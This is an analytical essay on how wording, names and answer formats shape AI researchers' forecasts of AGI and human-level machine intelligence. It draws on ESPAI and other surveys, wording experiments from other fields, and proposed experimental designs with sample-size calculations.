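| Understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | Yes | 58% |
| Recent large-scale machine learning is a significant step toward AGI | Yes | 57% |
| Automation through AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | No | 73% |
| Decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war | No | 36% |

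The survey team left AGI undefined because they expected some respondents to object to any definition. Instead, they told people to answer according to how they thought the community should use the term. This was reasonable for a survey about the state of a debate, but it means the 57% reflects respondents' views on what AGI is as well as on recent progress, and one could favor agreement while the other favors disagreement. Someone with a low bar for AGI might agree that recent models were a step toward it, and so might someone with a very high bar who thought any real progress counted.

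Respondents who rejected the term could also answer that a question was ill-posed. Few respondents chose this option, since all answers outside the agree-disagree scale, including "ill-posed" and "insufficiently informed", stayed below 20% for every question in the survey. If a large share of NLP researchers thought "AGI" was meaningless, "ill-posed" would have been the natural answer for them. However, some may have disagreed with the statements instead, and others may have skipped the survey because they knew it would raise the subject.

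The first and third rows of the table come closest to showing an effect of the name. Michael and colleagues found that 23% of respondents thought a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was plausible but disagreed that AGI should be a priority. They suggest that people can discuss the large-scale effects of NLP without getting into the debate about AGI. Perhaps some of this group would have agreed with the statement about AGI if it had used a plainer term. But the two statements differ in much more than the name, since one is about what could plausibly happen and the other is about what a particular group of scientists should work on. A respondent could consistently expect an economic upheaval and think that economists should be the ones to study it.

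People who thought AGI should be a priority were twice as likely to see recent work as progress toward it (74%, against 37% of the rest). This could be sound reasoning, since something that is getting closer deserves more attention, or a general like or dislike of the term could have affected both answers. The survey used only one wording, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

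The AAAI report includes a survey with 475 respondents. Of those who answered a question on how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body, for example. The 76% may therefore describe only the people who wanted to give an opinion about AGI, who could be its strongest advocates, its strongest critics, or a mixture.

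Field's survey defined AGI as "AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists", with or without other advanced abilities. Field chose this definition because it is a concrete benchmark but still covers various ideas of superhuman AI. Among respondents, 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 27% agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce it.

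This is an unusual definition of "AGI". It compares the machine with the best scientists instead of a typical person, and it does not require the machine to be general. A program that did physics better than any physicist but could do nothing outside science would count. A respondent who read the definition carefully and one who relied on the ordinary sense of the term could reasonably have given opposite answers to the same statement. Respondents are more likely to overlook an unfamiliar definition when it has a familiar name. Field's data include no group that read the same definition under another name.

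Field ran a randomized experiment in which people read different passages, such as an excerpt by the AI researcher Stuart Russell or a magazine article, but everyone saw the same term. Only 10% of the 1,090 people invited took part. The roughly ten safety researchers among them averaged 1.86 on a five-point scale for the "too far away" statement, while academics averaged 3.18. Both groups read the same name and definition, so this gap, like the one between the AGI conference and the most-cited authors, has to do with who responded.

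The similarity between Field's 27% and AAAI's 76% is partly a coincidence of how the results are summarized. Together they seem to show that around three-quarters of experts doubt that current methods lead to AGI, whether or not the survey defines AGI. But the 73% who did not agree with Field's statement include those who chose the neutral middle option, and "existing paradigms" is broader than scaling up current approaches.

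In one survey, the name was part of the event being forecast. Imagining the Digital Future's *thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports on 231 experts and analysts who answered questions about AGI in the fall of 2023. The first question was whether there would be scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, which 45% thought likely and 49% unlikely. A person could be certain that machines will do every job by 2040 and still answer "unlikely" because they think scientists will never agree on what to call AGI. Substituting "HLMI" would change the meaning of the question, because the answer depends on how scientists will use the word "AGI".

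None of these surveys had a comparison group that read another name, so they can't show whether a different name would have changed the answers. They do show that researchers will answer questions about AGI, whether or not it is defined, and that most of those who take part do not reject the term outright. This is weak evidence against the idea that "AGI" ruins a survey. There is even less evidence about "singularity", since none of these surveys asked researchers to estimate when one would happen.

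### When only the name changes: experiments with the public

Survey researchers outside AI have tested different names for the same thing for decades, and some of the effects are large. In the 1980s the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, asked randomly chosen respondents whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "welfare", and asked others the same question about "assistance to the poor". *The Effect of Question Wording on Public Support for Government Spending* (Rasinski, 1989) found that from 1984 to 1986, between 20% and 25% of those asked about welfare said the country was spending too little, compared with between 63% and 65% of those asked about assistance to the poor.

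Changing a few words produced a gap of about 40 percentage points, partly because the question defined neither term and respondents supplied their own definitions. Gregory Huber and Celia Paris (2013), in *Assessing the Programmatic Equivalence Assumption in Question Wording Experiments*, found that the two phrases brought different sets of programs to mind. The gap is therefore partly a definition effect, although it is often cited as proof of how much a name can affect answers. The closest counterpart in AI is a question like the one at the 2011 AGI conference, which left respondents to interpret the term themselves. The name has less room to affect answers to an ESPAI question, which defines HLMI.

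The experiment on "global warming" comes closer, because it included a short description. Jonathon Schuldt, Sara Konrath and Norbert Schwarz reported a survey of 2,267 American adults in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011). One version mentioned the idea that the world's temperature may have been "going up" over the past 100 years, called this "global warming", and asked whether it had been happening. The other version used "changing" and "climate change" instead. Overall, 67.7% of those asked about global warming thought it was real, compared with 74.0% of those asked about climate change.

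Nearly all of the difference came from Republicans, for whom the figures were 44.0% for global warming and 60.2% for climate change. Among Democrats, both figures were between 86% and 87%. Two features of this result matter for AI surveys. First, the description changed along with the name. Temperatures that have gone up have also changed, so a careful respondent should be at least as ready to accept the second version, which may explain some of the 16-point difference among Republicans. Second, an average can hide a name effect. If "AGI" annoys one group of researchers and doesn't affect the rest, the overall shift could be small even though the shift in that group is large.

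For *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They randomly assigned each person one of four terms ("artificial intelligence", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which products and services on a list used it. Among those given "artificial intelligence", 63% picked virtual assistants and 56% picked driverless cars, but most did not pick Google Translate or film recommendations, which also use it. The experiment shows what people associate with each term when it is not defined. It was not designed to test whether people judge the same system differently under different names, and "robotics" and "machine learning" mean different things.

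In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied the term for systems that make decisions about people. The first study asked 397 participants about the properties of the systems, and the second asked 622 to evaluate systems in particular uses. The term affected perceived properties, such as complexity, and evaluations, such as trust. This is good evidence that a name can matter when the task stays the same. However, the participants were laypeople with little besides the name to go on, so the results may not carry over to AI researchers, who know, for example, that "algorithm" covers both language models and sorting routines.

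Gao's essay gives a smaller example from an online poll of Americans. In it, 6% thought building superintelligent AI would be a good idea and 75% thought it a bad one. When the question was about AI that recursively improves itself, the figures were 12% and 69%. The response was somewhat more favorable even though self-improvement is close to what "singularity" means and might have been expected to sound more alarming. But the two phrases describe different things, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the name either.

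Experiments of this kind are good evidence that names can matter, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a survey of AI researchers. The largest effects appear when the question leaves the term undefined and when respondents have political feelings about it. The experiments also measured approval, belief and trust, and none asked respondents to estimate a number of years. A general feeling about a word translates more directly into an answer of "too little" or "too much" than into a year such as 2047.

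### Does expertise protect people from wording?

There is more thorough evidence from medicine than from AI on whether experts look past a label to the substance. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker, Harold Sox and Amos Tversky (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery offered better odds of being alive after five years, but some patients die during or soon after the operation.

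Some participants read that of 100 people who have surgery, 90 live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 after five. Others read the same odds as deaths, with 10 people dying during the treatment, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth. The radiation figures differed in the same way. The physicians were no more resistant to the wording than the patients were, and 84% of them chose surgery when they read about survival, compared with 50% when they read about mortality.

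These physicians were experts answering a question from their own work. The two descriptions were also complete, and every figure in one could be worked out from the other, so the objection that "200 people will be saved" might mean "at least 200" is weak here. However, the experiment changed how the outcomes were expressed rather than the name of a defined event, and "10 die" makes the risk of the operation vivid in a way that a new name might not.

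John Kelly and Cassandra Westerhoff (2010) came closer to testing a name swap on experts in *Does It Matter How We Refer to Individuals with Substance-Related Conditions?* They gave 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences a paragraph about a patient in trouble with a court-ordered treatment program. The paragraphs were identical except that half called the patient a "substance abuser" and half described a person with "a substance use disorder". The clinicians who read "substance abuser" agreed more strongly that the patient was personally to blame and should face punitive measures. So trained people given the same facts can react to the label. But these clinicians were judging blame, and "abuser" is close to an accusation, whereas "AGI" is at worst a word that some people find silly.

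Expertise seems most likely to protect against wording effects when it supplies a ready answer. A chemist asked for the boiling point of water will give the same figure whatever name the question uses for water. AI researchers have no such figure for HLMI, and few of them have thought about the date at length. They know a great deal about how the systems work, but the name in the question may still affect their forecasts. The 34-point figure comes from a choice between cancer treatments, so it is not a reliable guide to the size of any effect on dates.

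### An experiment that would measure the name effect

The experiment pairs each of two names with each of two definitions. One definition could be the ESPAI standard, under which machines can do every task, and the other the easier standard of 90% of tasks from the 2019 survey. For each definition, half the respondents would see the name "artificial general intelligence", spelled out in full, and the other half "high-level machine intelligence". All respondents would estimate the number of years until there is a 50% chance that the definition is met.

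Suppose the typical answers came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | More than 90% of tasks | Every task |
|---|---|---|
| "High-level machine intelligence" | 16 years | 24 years |
| "Artificial general intelligence" | 12 years | 18 years |

Changing the name (down each column) lowers the value by 25% in both columns, and changing the definition (across each row) raises it by 50% in both rows. The two effects are independent here, so analysts could correct for a difference in names by applying the same factor to any definition.

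People who see "artificial general intelligence" might instead skip the definition and answer from their own idea of it, in which case the bottom row might show 20 years under both definitions. The average answer would then be about 20 years under either name, and an experiment that compared only the averages would miss the name's large effect, which was to stop people from using the definition. This is the main reason to include a second definition instead of only swapping the names.

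The number of people needed depends on how widely answers vary. Since some respondents say 5 years and others 200, it makes sense to work with the natural logarithm of the years, which turns a percentage change into a fixed distance. For two groups of equal size, the number of people per group is approximately

*n* = 2 × *σ*² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *δ*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the log answers and *δ* is the difference to be detected. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

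Take a standard deviation of 1.2. This is an assumption, and it means that if the typical answer is 20 years, about two-thirds of answers lie between 6 and 66 years. A cut of 25%, say from 20 years to 15, is a distance of ln(0.75), or about 0.288. Then

*n* = 2 × 1.44 × 7.85 / 0.0828 ≈ 273

So the experiment needs about 270 people per name, or 550 in all, with a quarter of them in each cell of the table. Detecting a 25% increase, from 20 years to 25, would take about 450 people per name, because it is a smaller distance on the log scale (0.223) than a 25% decrease. If the standard deviation is 1.5 instead of the assumed 1.2, the original estimate of 270 people per name rises to about 430.

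Those numbers are for the average name effect. To test whether the name effect differs between the two definitions, as in the untidy case, the team would have to compare two differences, which gives a much noisier estimate. Detecting a gap of the same size, 0.288, between the two name effects takes four times as many people, or around 2,200 in total.

Most of the surveys in this section were far too small to test the effect of a name. If Müller and Bostrom had split their 170 responses between two names, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 40%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. AI Impacts, with 2,778 respondents in 2023, could have run this simple comparison of two names with a fifth of its sample.

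The required sample size also depends on how many respondents know the term. If 63% of respondents know "AGI" and only they react to it, a 25% cut among them becomes a cut of about 17% in the whole group, and the required sample rises to around 690 people per name. Asking respondents whether they had met the term before would let the team look at the two groups separately, but the question has to come at the end of the survey, after the forecast, so that it doesn't draw attention to the name.

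The experiment needs a rule, set in advance, for handling answers of "never". ESPAI's figure for such answers, 100,000,000 years, does little harm when analysts average probability curves, but it would distort a comparison of average logarithms. If only 2% of respondents answered "never" and the team used that figure, the standard deviation of the logarithms would roughly double, from 1.2 to about 2.5, and the experiment would need more than four times as many respondents. A better approach would be to compare the share of "never" answers under each name separately, and to use medians for the dates.

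The team would also have to keep both names out of the invitation and reveal them only after people had started the survey. Otherwise, people who dislike "AGI" could decline at the outset, and the groups would no longer be alike. This would protect the comparison of dates, but it would not show whether the name affects who takes part. Counting the respondents who quit on the page where the name first appears would provide some of that information. Getting the rest would require a second experiment that randomly assigns the names in the invitations.

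## Tasks or occupations: two wordings, answers decades apart

In every round of ESPAI since 2016, AI Impacts has randomly assigned respondents to one of two descriptions of complete automation, though it has never tested two names against each other. The resulting gap between forecasts is the largest wording difference that anyone has measured among AI researchers. In the newest round, from December 2024, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task (HLMI) by 2042, but a 50% chance that they could do every occupation ("full automation of labor", or FAOL) only by 2098.

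AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article that gives both dates, reports that the survey team still does not know why they are so far apart. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew its list from. That could shift both dates, but it is a poor explanation for the gap between them, since the questions were assigned at random.

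| Survey | HLMI, 50% year | FAOL, 50% year | Gap in years | Years away, HLMI and FAOL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 45 and 120 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 37 and 142 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 24 and 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 18 and 74 | 4.1 |

Reanalysis has slightly changed some of these figures. The original 2017 paper on the first survey put FAOL 122 years away rather than 120. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, which Portfolio still uses. Grace and colleagues attribute the change to 2060 to small differences in code and data cleaning.

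The gap in years has nearly halved since 2022, but FAOL has stayed about four times as far away as HLMI. The ratio is similar for the earlier dates in the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the chance of HLMI reached 10% in 2027 and the chance of FAOL reached 10% in 2037, about 4 and 14 years after the survey. These dates suggest that the gap is not just a result of how the 2116 date for FAOL was calculated. Respondents who answered in the fixed-years format usually gave no probability for any date more than 50 years away, so for them a date in the next century comes from extending a fitted curve. The 10% dates need no such extension, and FAOL is still more than three times as far away as HLMI. If the two questions were about the same thing, the dates should roughly match.

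### Two definitions and a random draw

The two definitions share most of their wording. The differences lie in what machines have to do and in what surrounds the question.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | every task | every occupation |
| Standard | better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided | the same |
| What to set aside | aspects where being human is an advantage in itself | the same |
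| Feasible or adopted? | feasible | feasible |
| Assumption about science | no major negative disruption | none |
| Lead-in questions on occupations | none | dates for four named jobs, then for a job likely to be among the last |
| Respondents in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |

The four named jobs were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. After estimating dates for these, respondents thought of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable, and estimated a date for that too. They reached the question about all occupations only after this.

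The groups differ in size because the survey team gave more respondents to the questions it considered more important or for which it wanted a larger sample. This does not bias the comparison because, as Grace explains, the software picked people at random for each version, so even a smaller group is a fair sample of everyone who took part. Each group also included people who answered in each format, so the gap between formats cannot explain the gap between the questions.

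The survey team evidently meant the two standards to be close, since the last line of the FAOL definition uses "carry out the task" to mean doing an entire occupation.

### Why the order is backwards

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks that make up a surgeon's work, such as examining a patient, deciding whether to operate, and operating. The same goes for every other occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. It might come earlier, because people also do tasks that belong to no occupation, and machines could become able to do every job before they can do all of those other tasks.

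A respondent who accepts this reasoning should give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI at every date:

*F*ᵢ(FAOL, *t*) ≥ *F*ᵢ(HLMI, *t*)

If that holds for each respondent, it also holds for the average. In 2023 the average probability of HLMI by 2047 was 50%, so the average probability of FAOL by 2047 should have been at least 50%. A straight line between the two published points for FAOL (10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116) gives a probability of about 15%.

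No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both questions, but the averages imply a minimum share who would have done so if asked both. Someone who puts the events in the logical order would give HLMI by 2047 no higher a probability than FAOL. Someone who reverses them could give HLMI a probability at most 100 percentage points higher, and only by being certain that HLMI will have arrived by then and that FAOL will not. For the average gap to be 35 points, at least 35% of respondents must hold views that put the two events in the wrong order, apart from sampling error. Since hardly anyone is certain of both, the real share is probably well over half.

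This puzzle depends on how HLMI is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the gap as an example of a framing effect, but uses Müller and Bostrom's easier definition, which covers only most professions. Under that definition, the order would not be odd, because "all occupations" is the harder standard and should get the later date.

### Do tasks add up to occupations?

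The obvious objection is that an occupation is more than a list of tasks, and Grace and colleagues call the relationship between the two debatable. A head teacher draws up timetables, interviews applicants and calms angry parents. Someone could build a machine for each of these tasks and still not have one that can run a school, because a head also has to notice which problem needs attention today, weigh it against the others, and keep the whole school in mind for years.

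However, a head teacher also notices things and makes trade-offs. If "every task" really means every task, it includes both of these, as well as running the school. The cost version of the objection has the same weakness. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each of which costs $10 when a person does it and $8 when a machine does. The machines save $20 in total, but this saving disappears if coordinating them costs more than $20. However, the person was coordinating the tasks too, and if machines also do *that* more cheaply, they must be cheaper overall.

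The objection works only if respondents take "task" to mean something short and well specified. If they do, HLMI is an easier standard than intended, and some of the gap is a definition effect, since the two groups would have predicted dates for different events. The definition allows this reading, and the word "task" suggests a small piece of work more readily than a career.

The 2023 survey offers a partial test, because it also asked about 39 individual tasks. The combined forecast put one of these, researching and writing a high-quality machine learning paper, 19 years away. Writing such papers is much of an AI researcher's job, yet the occupation "AI researcher" got a later date than any of the 39 tasks, the last of which was 27 years away. Respondents therefore dated the job at least eight years later than its main product, even though they knew the work well. Part of this gap is justified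 because the criteria differed. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, whatever the price, while for an occupation the machine had to be better and cheaper than human workers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if researchers think of a job as something larger than its tasks.

A narrow reading of "task" does not explain every result. Respondents put solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, but put HLMI, which covers every task, only 24 years away. This hints that they did not take the word "every" quite literally. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because mostly different people answered the two questions, and because machines may not have to solve a problem that no human worker has solved in order to outperform human workers.

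The gap is also large. Respondents' beliefs could explain all of it only if they expected machines to outperform people at every well-defined task, including those that make up AI research, for about seven decades while machines still could not take over some occupations. This view is consistent, but it is a strong claim about the economy, and hundreds of researchers seem unlikely to have arrived at it independently.

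### Differences that have nothing to do with tasks

Only the HLMI group read the instruction to assume that scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Respondents in the FAOL group were free to allow for wars, pandemics and bans, and allowing for them should make their dates later. The direction is right, and a short calculation shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose that the two events are otherwise the same, and that a disruption is as likely in worlds where AI would have advanced quickly as in worlds where it would not. If *d* is the probability that a disruption comes first and stops the event from happening by 2047, then

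15% = 50% × (1 − *d*)

which gives *d* = 70%. The average respondent would need to expect, with a probability of 70%, a catastrophe or a halt severe enough to hold up AI past 2047. They would also have had to think of it unprompted, since nobody in the FAOL group saw the sentence that raises the subject. A few respondents may have reasoned this way, but the missing assumption can hardly account for more than a small part of the gap.

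Another possibility is that respondents estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when they would become feasible. Grace and colleagues raise this based on their think-aloud tests of the questions. Both definitions tell respondents to consider feasibility, but the names may weaken that instruction. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy in which nobody has a job, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine. This is the only explanation in which the names could have a large effect. It also makes the late date reasonable, because employers, regulators and customers might take decades to replace the last human worker after a cheaper machine became possible.

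Grace and colleagues report that respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople than respondents had given in 2016, even though AI had advanced a great deal in between. The delay probably reflects disappointment with progress in general, or a change in who answered, as much as any confusion about adoption. The slow arrival of driverless trucks on the roads might have led some respondents to push back the date for truck drivers, but forecasts for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey also moved later, and the task questions were explicitly about what a lab could build.

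Respondents may also have counted physical work, such as fitting pipes, as part of an occupation but not as a "task", particularly in a question about machine "intelligence". If so, the two groups were dating different events, and only the group asked about occupations was taking robotics into account.

The jobs that respondents named as likely to be among the last count against this explanation. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers using an official American classification of occupations:

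| Category of the job named | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

Most of these are desk jobs, and respondents most often named work close to their own. If they expect mental work to be automated last, excluding physical work from HLMI would remove some of the easier tasks and keep the hardest, so its date should barely change. The forecast for "AI researcher" supports the same conclusion, because it was later than the forecast for HLMI even though the job needs no unusual dexterity.

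### Thinking of examples first

The lead-in questions are the remaining possible explanation for the gap. Before dating FAOL, respondents had to consider five separate jobs, including one they had picked for being hard to automate. Once they had said when that job would be automated, they could not consistently give an earlier date for all jobs. The HLMI group was not asked these questions, so it was not reminded how much the word "every" covers.

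Psychologists have a theory of what happens when people break a category into examples. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set it out in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and not of the event itself, by weighing how much evidence comes to mind for it and for its alternative. If *s*(*A*) is the support for hypothesis *A* and *s*(*B*) the support for its alternative *B*, the judged probability of *A* is

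*P*(*A*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)]

Unpacking a hypothesis, which means listing some of the ways it could be true, tends to make people judge it more likely, because the list brings to mind possibilities they would otherwise overlook. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students estimated, on average, a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%.

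The theory concerns hypotheses that can be true in several ways, any one of which is enough. "At least one occupation is not automatable by 2050" is such a hypothesis, because it is true if surgeons, AI researchers or head teachers cannot be automated by then. "All occupations are automatable by 2050" is not, because it requires every occupation to be automatable. Listing examples such as truck drivers and surgeons therefore adds support to the first hypothesis rather than to FAOL, which lowers the judged probability of FAOL by any given year and moves the forecast later. The actual gap is in this direction.

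For example, suppose a respondent finds the case for full automation by 2050 as strong as the case against, gives each a support of 1, and so answers 50%. The respondent then considers the case against separately for surgeons (0.8), AI researchers (1.2) and all other occupations (1). The case against now has a total support of 3, so the probability falls to 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, even though the respondent has learned nothing new about AI.

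But Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004), in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, found that unpacking a category into unlikely examples can make it seem less probable. Truck drivers and retail salespeople may be weak examples of jobs that would be automated late, so thinking about them could make full automation feel nearer. The job that respondents chose themselves should make it feel further away, since they selected it as one of the strongest examples.

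Unpacking seems unlikely to produce a gap this large. A fall from 50% to 15% lowers the odds in favor from even to about 1 to 5.7, so the case against would have to become nearly six times as strong relative to the case for. In the example about causes of death, unpacking roughly doubled the odds. The figures are not strictly comparable, because those students judged each cause separately while the FAOL respondents gave a single answer for all occupations. This difference should, if anything, make the effect in ESPAI smaller.

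Even if unpacking explains much of the gap, the later date could be the more accurate one. People tend to overestimate the chance that many things will all happen. If ten independent hurdles each have a 90% chance of being cleared by some date, the chance of clearing all ten is only 35%, which is lower than most people guess. One advance may help automate many jobs, so their chances are not independent and the true figure would be higher. The lead-in questions may still have corrected an overestimate that remained in the HLMI group's answers.

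### Experiments that would separate the causes

AI Impacts could test each explanation by changing only one feature of a question and randomly assigning respondents to the original or the changed version.

| Possible cause | Change to make | Result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about science | add the assumption to the FAOL question | FAOL moves earlier |
| Four named jobs | leave these questions out | FAOL moves earlier |
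| Naming one of the last jobs | leave this question out | FAOL moves earlier |
| Adoption mistaken for feasibility | ask for a date of adoption as well, in a separate box | the feasibility date for FAOL moves earlier |
| Physical work left out of "tasks" | state that tasks include manual work | HLMI moves later |
| Narrow reading of "task" | state that doing a whole job counts as one task | HLMI moves later |
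| The name | replace "full automation of labor" with an invented label | FAOL moves earlier |

Researchers could also test the effect of the lead-in questions in reverse, by asking the same questions about jobs before the HLMI question. If HLMI forecasts then move later, towards 2100, the examples matter more than the difference between tasks and occupations. If the forecasts don't change, either the examples matter little or respondents don't regard jobs as relevant to tasks.

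These experiments would be feasible. The 2023 gap between 24 and 93 years is 1.35 on a natural logarithmic scale, so a cause responsible for a quarter of it would shift the answers by about 0.34. Using the formula and the assumed standard deviation of 1.2 from the name experiment, detecting this shift takes about 200 people per version. The FAOL answers may well be more spread out, and a standard deviation of 2 would raise the number to about 550. The 774 people who answered the FAOL question in 2023 would have been enough for a few of these comparisons if the standard deviation were 1.2, but for none if it were 2.

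Some of this work can be done without a new survey. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers from 2023, so analysts can check how often respondents gave the same date for FAOL as for the hard-to-automate job they had named. If the two dates usually match, the job question probably determined the FAOL answer. This evidence would be suggestive but not conclusive, because a respondent who had thought the matter through would also give the same date twice.

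### One forecast or two

Grace and colleagues report the two dates separately. In the 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski instead combined the answers to both questions into one forecast, which reaches a 50% probability in 2073. The survey team already merges the two answer formats with equal weight, even though it does not know which is more accurate. Combining the questions takes a similar approach to the two descriptions of the event.

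The average of the two forecasts depends on how much weight each question gets. This can be roughly illustrated with two simple curves that pass close to the published 10% and 50% points for 2023. In the HLMI curve, the probability that the milestone has not been reached halves every 24 years; in the FAOL curve, it halves every 93 years. If both questions count equally, the average reaches 50% in 2067. If every respondent counts equally, HLMI gets 69% of the weight and the average reaches 50% in 2057. The real curves have a different shape, so neither year is a substitute for Adamczewski's figure, but the ten-year difference comes entirely from the weights. Counting respondents equally makes the average depend on how many people the survey team chose to show each question. Counting the questions equally avoids that problem and treats neither wording as a better measure than the other.

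Combining the two dates makes sense only if the questions are about the same event. If respondents took "every task" to mean something easier than "every occupation", then 2073 combines correct answers to two different questions. If they dated the same event and the wordings biased their answers in opposite directions, the combined date should be closer to what they think than either date alone. But both wordings could also bias answers in the same direction, and averaging would not remove that error.

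This choice reflects a disagreement about what the survey measures. On one view, researchers have no stable opinion about the date and come up with an answer when asked. Several results from 2023 fit this view. The most skipped of the survey's ordinary questions was about when the job of AI researcher could be automated, which 10% left blank even though it was their own job. And when Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, only 10% answered "a lot", even though the forecasts varied enormously. Researchers who had often discussed the date with colleagues would presumably have noticed how much their forecasts differed.

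On the other view, researchers do have an opinion, but a single question measures it badly. The best evidence is how the two forecasts have moved since 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast time to HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the time to FAOL fell from 142 years to 93, both drops of about 35%. By the end of 2024 they had fallen by a further 25% and 20% respectively. Separate groups of people answered the two questions, so if they had been improvising, their answers would be unlikely to fall at nearly the same rate. More likely, both sets of answers reflect the same change of mood after a period of rapid progress. The earlier data fit this view less well, since from 2016 to 2022 the forecast date for HLMI came somewhat closer while the date for FAOL moved further off.

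A third estimate from the 2023 survey is closer to the HLMI answers. Respondents said how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. Someone who had seen a fifth of the distance covered in five years would have 20 years to wait at the same pace. The median wait by this method was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This does not prove that the HLMI wording is the right one, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in all of them, and the estimate depends on the pace staying constant.

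These results suggest that researchers share a sense of how quickly AI is approaching but have no firm date in mind. A shared sense of speed would explain why the two forecasts have moved together since 2022, and the lack of a date would explain why changing "task" to "occupation" can quadruple the predicted wait. The survey team could test this by asking the same people both questions in random order, pointing out any conflict, and letting them revise their answers. If most people settled on similar dates whichever question came first, they would have had a view that the single questions missed. If the revised dates still depended on the order, respondents would have no underlying date in mind that better wording could reveal.

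## How the form of the answer changes the forecast

If researchers have no firm date in mind, their forecasts may also depend on the form of the answer. ESPAI tests this with its fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, which use the same name and definition. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years in the fixed-years format and 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format.

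A gap this large is easy to mistake for an effect of terminology. If one survey asked for the date of "AGI" and another asked for the probability of "HLMI" within 20 years, the answers could differ by a factor of two even if the choice of term had no effect.

### One belief, two sets of answers

Suppose a researcher thinks that HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already, and that there is a 50% chance of it within 20 years. The chance in each year is then about 3.4%, and the probability that HLMI has arrived by year *t* is

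*F*(*t*) = 1 − 2^(−*t*/20)

In the fixed-years format, the survey supplies the dates. For 10, 20 and 50 years, the formula gives 29%, 50% and 82%. In the fixed-probabilities format, the survey supplies the probabilities, and the researcher has to work backwards:

*t* = 20 × log₂[1 / (1 − *p*)]

This gives about 3, 20 and 66 years for 10%, 50% and 90%. Both sets of answers describe the same curve, though they look quite different, so the researcher could give either without changing their mind.

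The formats can also be compared without fitting curves. Suppose the median date for a 50% chance is 40 years away. If respondents are consistent, the half who gave that date or an earlier one would put the probability within 40 years at 50% or more, and the other half would put it at 50% or less. The median answer to "How likely is it within 40 years?" should therefore be 50%, apart from chance differences between the groups, but in the 2016 survey it was 30%.

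### How large the gap is

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the median answers in both formats, and several of them happen to concern the same date:

| Event | Years from 2016 | Chance when the survey supplied probabilities | Chance when the survey supplied years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver automatable | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver automatable | 20 | 90% | 75% |
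| Retail salesperson automatable | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon automatable | 10 | 10% | 5% |
| Surgeon automatable | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher automatable | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| Full automation of labor | 50 | 10% | 3% |

Respondents gave the event a lower chance when the survey supplied the years, so their forecasts were later. The only exception in the table is for truck drivers at 10 years, where the forecasts agree. The gaps are widest, at 40 percentage points, for surgeons and AI researchers 50 years ahead.

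The raw answers from 2023 show a similar pattern. According to Adamczewski, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format put a 10% chance of HLMI at 5 years and a 50% chance at 20. In the fixed-years format, the median probability reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40, twice as long in both cases. The formats differed less for full automation of labor, where the median date for a 10% chance was 40 years away in one and 50 in the other.

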